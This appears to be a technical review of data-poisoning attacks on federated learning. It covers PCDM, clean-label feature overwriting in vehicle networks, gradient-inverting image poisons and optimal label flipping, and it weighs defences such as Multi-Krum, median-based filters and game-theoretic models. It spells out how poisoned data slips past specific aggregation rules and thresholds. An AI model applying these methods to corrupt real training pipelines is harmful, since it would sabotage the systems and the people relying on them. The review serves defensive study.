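The PCDM paper concludes that PCDM is a substantial threat to all the defences tested. That is a reasonable reading of the SignGuard results. SignGuard's model lost 4.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 6.8 on CIFAR-100, and was only slightly better than the undefended model.

On CIFAR-10, LASA's accuracy fell 6.1 points, more than plain averaging's did, but was still the highest at the end. On CIFAR-100, it fell 2.8 points while plain averaging's fell 10.7, so LASA prevented about three-quarters of the damage. That result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the attack bypasses current defences.

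It is also strange that LASA was 1.7 points more accurate than plain averaging on CIFAR-10 without any attackers, since discarding honest updates shouldn't normally help. Xu, Zhang and Hu had found it 0.7 points less accurate in their own tests. If ordinary variation between training runs explains this discrepancy, it could also explain part of the 6.1-point loss.

Multi-Krum barely changed under the attack, losing 0.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.0 on CIFAR-100. On average, six of the 20 updates in each round would be malicious, few enough for Krum's guarantee to hold. Sun and colleagues don't report which updates Multi-Krum kept, so it's unclear whether it usually rejected the poisoned ones or they did little harm to a model that was already much worse.

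However, Multi-Krum lowered accuracy by almost 7 points on CIFAR-10 and 13 on CIFAR-100 when there was no attack. Plain averaging would have given the server a better model even with 30% malicious clients.

How much Multi-Krum lowers accuracy seems to depend on the setup. In the SignGuard experiments, where the rule was given the number of malicious clients, accuracy fell by less than 0.1 points on CIFAR-10. In the LASA experiments, it fell by 5 points on CIFAR-10 and 13 on CIFAR-100, much like the PCDM results. The LASA paper describes Multi-Krum as keeping only one update, which is what the original Krum does. This discards most of what the honest clients have learned. A version that averages more updates would probably be more accurate without an attack, but it might also let more of PCDM's poison through.

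The robust aggregation tests included only PCDM, so they can't show whether it gets past these rules more easily than other attacks do. The SignGuard paper allows a rough comparison with label flipping. When 20% of clients reversed the order of all ten CIFAR-10 labels, ResNet-18's accuracy under plain averaging fell by 1.2 points, and the models under Multi-Krum and SignGuard were about equally accurate. With the same share of malicious clients, PCDM lowered accuracy under plain averaging by 2.6 points. The two studies trained their models differently, but this is some evidence that PCDM can do more damage than flipping every label.

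Unlike LFighter, none of the eleven defences looks for the specific neurons that a label flip affects. PCDM would probably do well against such a defence because it leaves labels unchanged. The experiments left out the kind of defence against which keeping the original labels should help most. They also left out FLTrust and similar methods that rely on clean data held by the server.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, criticise the field for testing defences in isolation, with few attacks and inconsistent settings. Their shared benchmark of 15 attacks and 17 defences would be a good place to test PCDM independently. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (2026) reports that backdoor attacks that look strong in idealised simulations often become unreliable when the server picks clients at random and their data differ. PCDM's main tests included both conditions,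 but it caused its largest losses when the attacker controlled 30% of the clients. With 5%, the loss on CIFAR-10 was about 2 points.

### A larger shift does more damage

Sun and colleagues measured the trade-off between damage and concealment on Fashion-MNIST. When they increased the mean or standard deviation of the poisoning vector, the shared model became less accurate, but the malicious updates moved further from the honest ones. Training the generator for longer or letting it take more steps made the generated pictures more like real ones, which made the attack harder to detect but less harmful.

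They also say that adding the poisoning vector makes the attack both more damaging and better concealed. This doesn't fit well with the finding that a larger vector makes the updates more conspicuous. A small vector might improve both damage and concealment before the trade-off begins, but they don't explain how.

The PCDM paper treats an attack as stealthy if the distance between malicious and honest models is below about 15 after PCA has reduced the models to a few dimensions. Like the concealment score used for PoiCGAN, this limit doesn't account for how much honest models vary. In the VagueGAN paper, Sun and colleagues tested MCD against clients that added light noise to their images. Four clients scored much higher than the rest, though three of them were only 10 to 13 from the honest baseline. Those three stood out because the baseline clients' models varied by less than 3.

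The trade-off also limits how far an attacker should move the inputs. Even with the original labels, PCDM's updates became easier to detect as its pictures moved away from the real data. The settings that Sun and colleagues recommend produce noisy pictures that still resemble the client's own.

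## Vehicle networks: original labels with extreme feature values

PCDM's pictures had to stay fairly close to real ones to avoid detection. The attacker in *Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues, 2026) also keeps the original labels, but moves a few measurements to the far end of their range.

### Authentic messages can be false

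Connected vehicles constantly broadcast safety messages with their position, speed, acceleration and heading, which other vehicles use to avoid collisions. Digital certificates authenticate these messages, but an authentic message can still be wrong, as Kamel, Wolf and colleagues point out in *VeReMi Extension* (2020). They simulated traffic in part of Luxembourg City in which 30% of the vehicles misbehave, for example by reporting false positions, replaying old messages or flooding the network. The honest vehicles also have sensor errors.

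Sagduyu and colleagues use this dataset to train a small neural network that classifies each message as benign or malicious from up to 22 features. Each vehicle trains on its own data. There is no server, so vehicles exchange models directly with their neighbours and average the ones they receive. A poisoned model can therefore spread between vehicles as they move.

### Overwriting a few numbers

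The attacker first uses SHAP, a method that estimates how much each feature contributes to a prediction, to find the features that matter most to the classifier. For each one, the attacker looks up a value higher than those in more than 99% of malicious messages. The attacker then writes these values into 10% of the benign messages on each compromised vehicle and leaves them labeled "benign".

Suppose a vehicle has 400 benign and 300 malicious messages. After the attack, 40 messages labelled "benign" have the extreme values. Only about three malicious messages reach the extreme value of any one feature, and probably fewer reach all of them at once. Almost every training example with these values is therefore labelled "benign", so the model learns that they indicate a harmless message.

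This also explains why accuracy on clean data hardly changes. If the model misclassified all three of those malicious messages, its accuracy on 700 similar messages would fall by only 0.4 percentage points.

Sagduyu and colleagues measure the attack's success by writing the same extreme values into malicious test messages and counting how many the model classifies as benign. They present the results as curves, without percentages. As the number of compromised vehicles grows, attack success rises significantly and clean accuracy stays nearly constant. With their defence, attack success stays low and clean accuracy is about the same.

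The example suggests why the number of compromised vehicles matters. In a network of 94 such vehicles, at most about 280 malicious messages would fall in the extreme corner. Five compromised vehicles would add 200 poisoned ones, and 40 would add 1,600. This comparison is only a rough guide, because the model also learns from malicious messages just outside the corner.

The extreme values work like a trigger, although Sagduyu and colleagues say the attack has no explicit one. The attack helps a malicious message only if the message contains those values. Sagduyu and colleagues also later call clean test data "non-triggered". They say the attack blurs the boundary between the classes, but if it did so for ordinary messages, clean accuracy should fall.

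An earlier attack on network traffic better shows how large the effect can be. In *Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers*, Severi, Boboila and colleagues (2023) inserted malicious-looking traffic into benign samples, aiming for the 95th percentile of the malicious class in eight important features. Poisoning 0.1% of the training data made one type of classifier accept up to 70% of the malicious samples that carried the trigger, and poisoning 1% raised this to 95%. The F1 score on clean data, which combines missed detections and false alarms, changed by less than 0.04 on average.

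### The same signs as a flipped label

An outlier can escape tests of direction if it lies along a feature that honest data never use. This attack is more like the lookalike in the cat-and-dog example, because it uses features that the model relies on to recognise malicious messages. The effect of a poisoned message labelled "benign" on the output weights therefore opposes that of honest malicious messages to the extent that their features overlap, as it would for a malicious message relabelled "benign". It can't oppose the effect of honest benign messages, because there are only two classes and the last hidden layer replaces negative numbers with zero.

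The biases don't separate the two attacks either. If a vehicle has 70 benign and 30 malicious messages, and the model classifies them all correctly with full confidence, the average bias gradient at the malicious neuron is 0.30 − 0.30 = 0. If the attacker overwrites seven benign messages so that the model classifies them as malicious, the gradient becomes 0.37 − 0.30 = 0.07. Relabelling seven malicious messages as benign gives 0.30 − 0.23, which is also 0.07.

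Keeping the label therefore offers little protection against a neighbour that examines the output layer. Sagduyu and colleagues didn't test this, since their defence examines the training data. It is also doubtful that the attack is clean-label in the strict sense, because an expert who saw a message with several values typical of the worst attacks might well reject the label "benign".

### Flipped labels in the same kind of network

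Some of the same researchers had already studied label flipping with this dataset and the same size of neural network in *Distributed Federated Learning for Vehicular Network Security* (Demir, Jafari and colleagues, 2025). They used 64,779 messages from the morning rush hour and looked only at flooding attacks. Of the 100 vehicles, 94 had data. The attacker chose the vehicles whose models were most accurate when trained alone, then flipped their labels in both directions with a set probability. Without an attack, average accuracy was 80.0%.

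| Vehicles poisoned | 25% of labels flipped | 50% flipped | 75% flipped | All flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 76.9% | 75.3% | 74.4% | 73.8% |
| 47 | 75.8% | 73.1% | 73.1% | 66.2% |
| 70 | 75.4% | 71.7% | 62.3% | 53.1% |

Randomly flipping half of a vehicle's labels makes them uninformative about the messages. With 70 vehicles poisoned this way, the network still reached 71.7% accuracy, presumably because the other 24 had correct labels. When every label was flipped on 70 vehicles, the least accurate vehicle fell to 31.5%, compared with 70.4% without an attack.

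The two results can't be used to judge whether flipping labels is stronger than overwriting features. The flipping attack changed between a quarter and all of a vehicle's labels, while the 2026 attack changed 10% of the benign messages. More importantly, the flipping study measured accuracy on ordinary messages, while the 2026 study measured attack success only on malicious messages with the extreme values.

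In a follow-up, *Targeted Attacks and Defenses for Distributed Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks*, Demir, Erpek and colleagues (2025) flipped labels only from malicious to benign. When they flipped all the malicious labels on 25, 47 and 70 well-connected vehicles, the models missed 56%, 70% and 84% of malicious messages, respectively. The missed messages were still ordinary ones, with no planted values.

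Another test used a backdoor that set a message's position to (0, 0) and changed its label from malicious to benign. When one vehicle trained alone, poisoning 10% of the data caused the model to accept 94% of malicious messages with that position. The model missed 26% of ordinary malicious messages, compared with 27% before the attack, and its false alarm rate rose only from 15% to 16%. An attack that changes labels can therefore leave performance on clean data almost unchanged, as long as the false association applies only to inputs with the planted values.

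Sharing models made this backdoor harder to plant. With ten compromised vehicles, the average success rate barely exceeded 20%, and reaching 90% took 70 vehicles.

### Would a range check catch it?

The simplest defence, rejecting any message with an impossible value such as a speed of 2,000 km/h, wouldn't stop the 2026 attack, because the attack's values come from the range of the malicious messages already in the data. The position (0, 0) would also pass, since it lies inside the simulated area.

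A check that compares each value with those of other benign messages is more promising. Suppose benign messages average 2 on some feature, with a standard deviation of 1, and malicious messages average 8, with a standard deviation of 2. The attacker would choose a value of about 13, far outside the benign range.

But the defender has to learn that range from data that may already contain poison. If 10% of the messages labelled "benign" have the value 13, the 99th percentile of the benign values is at least 13, so a limit set there lets all the poison through.

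Demir and colleagues avoid this problem in their defence against the position backdoor by using medians. For each value $x$, they calculate

$$\frac{|x - \text{median}|}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}}$$

where MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance from the median. The constant makes the result comparable to a number of standard deviations when the data are normally distributed. They remove messages that score above 2. In the example, the poisoned messages would score more than 9 even with the poison included, because 10% of the data hardly moves a median. On the real backdoor, this check improved the detection of malicious messages by 38.8% on average and took about half a second for the whole dataset.

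Checking every feature this way would cause many false alarms. A limit of 2 standard deviations flags about 5% of normally distributed honest values, so with eight independent features it would flag about a third of honest messages. Some of those messages could report rare but important events, such as emergency braking.

The check could also miss some planted values. The 2026 attack always takes the top of the malicious range, but malicious messages may have unusually low values on some features. For instance, a flooding vehicle leaves very little time between messages, and its longest gaps may be normal for an honest vehicle.

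Another option is to check whether the features are consistent with each other. If an attacker overwrites a vehicle's speed but not its position, the distance between successive messages may no longer match the speed. Severi and colleagues handled such dependencies by finding a real malicious sample close to the desired values and copying a run of connections that produced it. They also generated realistic values for the less important fields. Sagduyu and colleagues' attacker overwrites each chosen feature separately, so consistency checks might expose the attack.

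### Checking features against labels

The defence that Sagduyu and colleagues propose asks whether a message labelled "benign" looks malicious. Each vehicle runs it once on its own data before training. It combines five scores:

- how much closer the message is to the average malicious message than to the average benign one
- how many of its important features lie in the malicious class's extreme range
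- the share of its 11 nearest neighbours labelled "malicious"
- the model's loss on it with the label "benign"
- how many near-identical messages also have the label "benign"

The distance score measures each feature in standard deviations:

$$s_{\text{dist}} = \sum_k \left(\frac{x_k-\mu_{B,k}}{\sigma_{B,k}}\right)^2 - \sum_k \left(\frac{x_k-\mu_{M,k}}{\sigma_{M,k}}\right)^2$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of each class. In the one-feature example, a poisoned message at 13 scores 11² − 2.5² = 115, while an honest benign message at 3 scores about −5. But if 10% of the messages used to compute the benign statistics are poisoned, the mean rises to 3.1 and the standard deviation to 3.4. The poisoned message's score then drops to 2, so it still stands out, but much less.

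The other scores can compensate for this. Poisoned messages with the same planted values could group together and evade the neighbour score, as in the linear models, but that would raise the duplicate score.

The defence adds up each message's weighted scores and flags messages whose total is at least 2.25 standard deviations above the average. It relabels the most suspicious as malicious, up to a set number, and can remove others. The relabelled poison becomes useful training data because the model learns from it that the extreme values are malicious.

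The threshold can fail if the attacker poisons more messages. The inequality that limits FedNIA also implies that at most 16.5% of any set of numbers can lie 2.25 or more standard deviations above the set's average. If the attacker overwrote 20% of a vehicle's benign messages and the overwritten messages all received the same score, that score could be at most two standard deviations above average, so the defence would miss all of them. The experiments poisoned 10%, which is below the 16.5% limit.

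The attacker also didn't adapt to the defence, which looks for the extreme values and repeated patterns that this attack creates. Results from a related defence for network traffic and malware suggest what might happen if the attacker did adapt. In *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments*, Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues (2024) group the benign-labelled samples by their most important features. They train first on the largest group, which they assume is clean, then gradually add the groups that the model fits best. Leaving out the last 20% of groups reduced the success of the standard network-traffic attack to between 0% and 6.5%. More poison got through when the attacker made it resemble benign traffic, but this version of the attack was also less effective.

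The vehicle defence also has to run on the compromised vehicle. This makes sense if the attacker can only corrupt the vehicle's data, but an attacker who controls its software could turn the check off.

### When is it worth attacking or defending?

Sagduyu and colleagues model the conflict as a game. The attacker decides whether to attack a fixed number of vehicles, and the defender decides whether to run the check. Let $r_A$ and $r_D$ be the attack's success rates without and with the defence, and let $c_A$ and $c_D$ be the costs of attacking and defending. Each cell gives the defender's payoff, then the attacker's.

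| | Attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Defend** | $-r_D-c_D,\ \ r_D-c_A$ | $-c_D,\ \ 0$ |
| **Don't defend** | $-r_A,\ \ r_A-c_A$ | $0,\ \ 0$ |

In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. Which equilibrium occurs depends on the costs and on $\Delta = r_A - r_D$, the amount by which the defence reduces the attack's success. Leaving aside exact ties, there are four cases:

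| Costs | Equilibrium |
|---|---|
| $c_A > r_A$ | No attack, no defence |
| $c_A < r_A$ and $c_D > \Delta$ | Attack, no defence |
| $c_A < r_D$ and $c_D < \Delta$ | Attack and defence |
| $r_D < c_A < r_A$ and $c_D < \Delta$ | Both players randomise |

In the last case, attacking pays only if the defender isn't checking, and checking pays only if the attacker is likely to attack. Neither can afford to be predictable, and the equilibrium probabilities are

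$$P(\text{attack}) = \frac{c_D}{\Delta}, \qquad P(\text{defend}) = \frac{r_A - c_A}{\Delta}$$

Suppose an attack succeeds 80% of the time without the defender's check and 20% of the time with it. Suppose also that attacking takes 0.5 off the attacker's payoff and checking takes 0.15 off the defender's. The attacker then attacks 25% of the time and the defender checks 50% of the time. Raising the attacker's deduction from 0.5 to 0.65 halves how often the defender needs to check, but the attacker still attacks 25% of the time. Reducing the defender's deduction or making the check more effective reduces attacks.

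Sagduyu and colleagues conclude that a stronger defence moves the system towards no attack. In their model, this happens because the randomised case becomes more common and attacks within it become rarer. The cost at which the attacker gives up completely stays at $r_A$.

The game assumes that the players choose at the same time. A defender who could publicly commit to a policy would do better. In the example, the defender loses 0.2 on average in the randomised equilibrium. Committing to always check would reduce the loss to 0.15, because the attacker would have no reason to attack. Committing to check slightly more than half the time would also deter the attacker, and would reduce the loss to about 0.075.

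These results concern whether to attack, not how many vehicles to attack. Attacking one vehicle has the same cost as attacking 40, so a larger attack always looks better to the attacker if it succeeds more often. An earlier game in *Securing NextG Systems against Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning* (Sagduyu, Erpek and Shi, 2023) is more realistic in this respect. The attacker alters labels and incurs a cost for each client it poisons, while the defender incurs a cost for each client it admits to the training. With a cost per vehicle, attacking another one is worthwhile only if the gain from greater success exceeds the added cost.

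## Inputs alone and labels alone: imitating a malicious gradient

A data poisoner can send the server only updates that training on some set of samples would produce. An attacker who controls only the inputs, or only the labels, can produce fewer of these updates. How much these restrictions limit the damage depends on the type of model and on how often the attacker can change the data.

### When data can replace any gradient

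In some systems, it doesn't limit the damage at all. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, proved this for personalised federated learning, in which every client keeps a local model $\theta_n$ and all the clients share a global model $\rho$. Training minimises

$$\sum_n L_n(\theta_n, D_n) + \lambda \sum_n \lVert \rho - \theta_n\rVert^2$$

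where $L_n$ is the loss of client $n$'s model on its own data $D_n$. The squared distances pull the local and global models towards each other. Each client reports the gradient of its own distance term, $2\lambda(\rho - \theta_n)$, so its data affect the global model only through its local model. An attacker who wants to send a particular gradient therefore needs only the right local model, and can get it by training on enough samples labelled by that model.

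Suppose each model is a single number. Nine honest clients have local models at 0 and so much data that their models hardly move. The global model settles at the average of all ten local models, so an attacker who wants it at 1 needs a local model at 10.

The theorem says that an attacker can steer the global model to a chosen target with gradients if and only if some dataset can bring it as close to that target as the attacker likes. It requires several conditions:

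- every client's loss is convex, so it has no separate valleys for training to get stuck in
- the learning rate is constant
- the attacker's gradients settle down to a fixed value
- a client that provides enough honest data eventually gets the local model that fits them, whatever the other clients do
- the pull between local and global models takes a suitable form, such as the squared distance

Farhadkhani and colleagues proved that linear and logistic regression meet the condition about honest data. Deep networks generally don't, because swapping two neurons changes the parameters without changing what the network computes, so there is no single correct set of parameters to recover. The theorem can still apply to a network's output layer if the earlier layers are frozen, but the attacker then has to create inputs that produce the feature vectors the attack requires.

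The theorem doesn't limit how strange or numerous the samples can be. In linear regression, a single sample is enough, but its input grows in proportion to the number of users, and its label grows with the square of that number. Farhadkhani and colleagues note that basic outlier detection could find such a sample. The attacker can keep the inputs to a normal size by using more samples, but then ten times as many users require about a hundred times as many samples. Attackers face the same choice between a few extreme samples and many ordinary ones against linear models that filter their data.

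They also tested the attack on handwritten digits, with ten honest users who had 6,000 images each. The attacker wanted the model to read every digit as the next one up, and needed only 2,000 samples. But these samples had pixel values outside the valid range, and a version restricted to valid values needed many more. The attacker also chose the labels, so this wasn't original-label poisoning.

Replacing the squared distance with the plain distance protected the global model from the gradient attack. In the one-number example, the global model then becomes the median of the local models instead of their average, so it stays at 0 however far away the attacker's model is.

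### When the server uses a robust rule

*On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning* (2024) proves that the best guarantees a server with robust aggregation can get against arbitrary updates are also the best it can get against poisoned data. By this measure, a defender who prepares for arbitrary updates, the stronger attack, gives up nothing against poisoned data.

Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2025), in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, found that arbitrary updates can harm a model's generalisation to new data more than poisoned data can. They calculated how much the model's loss can change when one honest training sample changes. If $f$ of $n$ clients are malicious, poisoned data add an amount proportional to $f/(n-f)$ to this change. Once a third of the clients are malicious, arbitrary updates can add at least an amount proportional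 to $\sqrt{f/(n-2f)}$. With 7 malicious clients out of 15, these expressions are 0.9 and 2.6, leaving out constant factors. In a simulation with 15 clients, arbitrary updates also caused larger errors than the worst poisoned data for every number of attackers from one to seven.

Their proof gives two reasons for the gap. Poisoned samples still produce gradients of the real loss function, which limits how large those gradients can be and how suddenly they can change. The poisoner also has to fix the dataset before training begins, while an attacker who writes updates can react to what the honest clients send. Recent attacks on neural networks remove the second restriction by letting the poisoner choose new data at every step.

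### Working backwards from a gradient

Bouaziz, El Mhamdi and Usunier (2024), in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Naturally Makes Data Poisons*, start from a harmful gradient and search for samples that produce nearly the same gradient. Geiping and colleagues had used a similar idea to make a model misclassify one chosen picture, but Bouaziz et al. aim to ruin the whole model.

At every training step, the attacker sees the model's current weights and knows how the server will combine gradients and update the model. The attacker can't see the honest samples in that step, so they estimate the honest gradients from their own collection of similar pictures. They then choose a harmful gradient, adjust the pixels of the poisoned images until the resulting gradient is as close to it as possible, and add the images to the training batch. The weights then change, and the attacker repeats the process at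 the next step.

The search method comes from privacy attacks, which reconstruct someone's private pictures from the gradient they sent. In those attacks a solution must exist because a real picture produced the gradient, but a harmful gradient may not correspond to any picture. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values to adjust, while the gradient has 1.6 million entries, one for each parameter of the main network in these experiments. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* reports that current methods can't make one batch reproduce another's gradient closely enough to fool a verifier, although a poisoner may not need a match that close.

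Bouaziz and colleagues tried three kinds of harmful gradient. Gradient ascent reverses the average gradient, so the model unlearns what it learned from the clean samples. The orthogonal attack turns the average gradient at a right angle to its original direction, so training stalls. Little is Enough, the attack that SignGuard stopped, shifts the average gradient by $z$ standard deviations.

A small share of poison makes reversing the average difficult. If a share $\alpha$ of the batch is poisoned, the average gradient is

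$$(1-\alpha)\,g_{\text{honest}} + \alpha\,g_{\text{poison}}$$

If 1% of the examples are poisoned, their average gradient must be 99 times as long as the average clean gradient just to cancel it. An attacker who submits gradients directly can multiply one by 99, but an image that produces such a large gradient may not exist.

The attacker may give a poisoned image any of the ten labels, but the paper doesn't explain how the attack picks one. A label can't change gradually like a pixel value, so the search presumably adjusts mostly the pixels. The images are new samples with no original label to keep. The attack therefore shows what an attacker can do by choosing inputs, but it isn't a strict test of poisoning that keeps the original labels.

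### How often accuracy fell to chance

The strongest result came from imitating the Little is Enough attack against a server that used plain averaging and ordinary gradient descent. With 1% poison and only valid images, three of the four training runs diverged, and the model ended up no better than chance (10% on CIFAR-10). Imitating gradient ascent or the orthogonal attack with the same amount of poison at most slowed training slightly.

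The difference may be partly because Bouaziz and colleagues chose the $z$ that moved the server's average furthest. Multi-Krum penalizes a shift that is too large, but under plain averaging a larger $z$ always moves the result further, so their formula has no maximum. The attack was therefore probably searching for images with very long gradients. A limit on gradient length might have stopped it, but they didn't test one.

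The results with Adam, a common optimiser that rescales gradients before each step, support this explanation. The table shows the model's best validation accuracy during training, which was 67.1% without an attack.

| Share of poison | Gradient ascent, sent directly | Gradient ascent, from images | Little is Enough, sent directly | Little is Enough, from images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.0% | 66.4% | 10.2% | 66.3% |
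| 10% | 10.0% | 63.6% | 10.1% | 65.7% |
| 20% | 10.0% | 61.2% | 10.2% | 62.1% |

Restricting the attack to images made it much weaker here. Gradients sent directly kept the model at chance with 1% poison, while images lowered its accuracy by only 5 or 6 points with 20%. The images also slowed training. The model reached its best accuracy after 4 passes through the data without an attack, and after 34 when 20% of the images imitated gradient ascent. A small vision transformer, another type of image network, fell to chance under some of the image attacks, but only with larger shares of poison.

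Multi-Krum, set to tolerate 10% poison, blocked almost all the images that imitated gradient ascent. With 5% poison, it accepted only 0.02% of them but 91% of those that imitated Little is Enough, and with the latter, accuracy fell drastically. Bouaziz and colleagues still found that Multi-Krum made the model more robust overall, because the images it accepted didn't always do much damage.

Malicious gradients were harder for Multi-Krum to detect here than in federated learning because it compared the gradients of individual samples. These vary much more than client updates, which average over a client's whole dataset, so a shift that looks normal for one sample could stand out in a client's update.

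### Valid images and unrestricted ones

Bouaziz and colleagues also compared three sets of permitted inputs under plain averaging. The attacker could use any numbers as pixels, only valid pixel values, or only images very close to a real one. Each restriction made the attack less effective. Saving the best model before accuracy collapsed also limited the damage.

In the strictest set, each image may differ from a real one by at most 32/255, summed over all the pixels. Taken literally, this lets the attacker change 32 of the 3,072 pixel values by one brightness level each. The intended limit may have been 32 levels per pixel value, which would be a visible change. Under the literal limit, the images are practically unaltered and the attacker's only real choice is the label. A picture of a cat labelled "dog" would be allowed, so this version is close to label flipping.

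### Changing only the labels

El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi (2025) studied the opposite restriction in *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels*. Their attacker can change a limited number of labels in each round but can't alter, add or remove inputs. A picture in a ten-class problem has only nine possible false labels, while its pixels can be changed in far more ways.

The attacker tries to make the poisoned gradient point as far as possible against the clean one. For a picture with features $x$ and true label $y$, the gain from changing the label to $c$ is

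$$\text{gain} = \Delta_c \cdot x - \Delta_y \cdot x$$

where $\Delta_c$ is the part of the clean gradient that belongs to class $c$'s weights. Training steps against the gradient, so the gain is proportional to how much an honest step would have increased the true label's lead over $c$ for that picture. The attacker calculates this for every picture and every false label, then makes the flips with the largest gains.

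If we ignore the biases in the cat, dog and bird model and use a large batch with equal numbers of typical cats and dogs, relabeling a typical cat at (2, 0, 0) as "dog" has a gain of 0.50. The best label change for an ambiguous cat at (1.6, 1.2, 0) has a gain of only 0.12. The attack is therefore more effective when it relabels clear examples, whose true labels are the most useful for training the model.

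El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi proved that no other choice of flips opposes the clean gradient more in a given round. Each flip adds a separate amount, so taking the flips with the largest gains must be best. The proof covers models with only an output layer and a server that uses plain averaging. It doesn't show that these flips lead to the lowest final accuracy, which also depends on every later round.

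They tested the attack on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with IID data, using logistic regression and a small neural network. It generally lowered accuracy more than randomly flipping the same number of labels, and they report that changing 5% of the labels was enough to reduce accuracy or make training unstable.

The attack also usually did more damage when the attacker had more labels to choose from, even though the number of false labels stayed the same. For example, an attacker who may change 80 labels in a batch of 1,600 could choose the 80 most damaging flips from 800 samples instead of 160.

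### How close did the flips get to a gradient attack?

The attack also worked when the server took the median of each parameter, or a trimmed mean that discards the highest and lowest 10% of values. In these tests, label flipping did almost as much damage as sending the Little is Enough gradient directly. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi suggest that gradients from real pictures with possible labels are too ordinary for these rules to remove completely.

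But the comparison probably made Little is Enough look weaker than it is. The version it used always shifts the average by three standard deviations, whereas Bouaziz and colleagues chose the most effective shift. With 5 malicious clients out of 100, almost no honest value would be three standard deviations out, so a trimmed mean that discards ten values at each end would remove nearly all the malicious ones, but a smaller shift could have survived. The size of the shift matters less for the median, which barely depends on how far out a value is once it's on the wrong side.

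The two attackers also had different amounts of access. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi matched the share of changed labels to the share of malicious clients. When the gradient attacker controls 10% of the clients, a label flipper who changes half of the labels they control needs access to 20% of the data to change 10% of the labels.

### Which half does more damage?

Nobody has run the two attacks on the same model with the same budget, so the published results don't show which is stronger. They favour the attacker who chooses inputs, since 1% poisoned images could reduce a neural network's accuracy to chance. But that happened with one optimiser and no defence, and the label-flipping experiments used simpler models and different training settings.

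There is reason to expect inputs to be more powerful than labels when the attacker controls very few samples. In logistic regression, a sample's error vector has length at most $\sqrt{2}$, but its gradient also grows with the length of its input. An attacker who chooses the input can make both the error and the input large, so each sample can do more damage. A limit on gradient length would remove much of this advantage.

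Both attackers need to see the model at every step. The label attacker needs to know more than the image attacker, because its rule uses the clean gradient of the whole batch, including the honest samples. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi suggest that an attacker without this access could train a substitute model, but they expect the attack to be weaker and didn't test it.

This is a demanding assumption for an ordinary data poisoner, who submits some samples and waits. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi mention compromised labelling tools and dishonest crowd workers as realistic threats, but people usually label a dataset once, before training. A federated client sees the model once a round but usually takes many training steps before returning an update. An attacker who can replace the data at each step might be able to write that update directly. In the published version of *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes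 Powerful Data Poisoning* (2025), Bouaziz and colleagues call their set-up a worst case and "an impractical threat model for now".

### Would either attack pass inspection?

Neither study measured whether a person or an outlier detector would accept the poisoned samples. A valid image needs only valid pixel values, so it can look like random noise. Images from the unrestricted version would fail even a simple range check. The label-flipping attack uses only real images, but it tends to flip the labels of clear examples, which Paudice and colleagues' relabelling defence should find most easily.

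The studies also didn't test detectors that look for the direction of flipped labels. The Multi-Krum results show that some images could pass a distance test, but they don't show that those images would pass a test of individual output neurons. The label attack seems especially exposed to direction tests because it is designed to oppose the honest gradient. FLTrust, for example, gives no weight to an update that points against the server's own update.

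El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi measured the malicious clients' gradients and found them between 0.04% and 2.8% longer than the honest ones, so a length limit would miss them. The difference was much larger in the cat and dog calculation, where flipping the label made the gradient 6.9 times as long. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi may have found a smaller difference because their models were less confident. If a ten-class model gives every class a probability of 10%, the list of errors has a length of 0.95 whichever label the picture has. Averaging flipped samples with correctly labelled ones can also hide the difference.

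Boudou and colleagues suggest that clients could use zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method, to show that their updates come from a dataset they committed to at the start, without revealing the data. This would stop attackers who write their own updates or choose new images or labels at every step. It wouldn't stop a poisoner who fixes the data in advance, but that attacker has less power over a neural network. Lu, Kamath and Yu found that such a poisoner can push a model to certain target parameters only if the share of poison exceeds a threshold.
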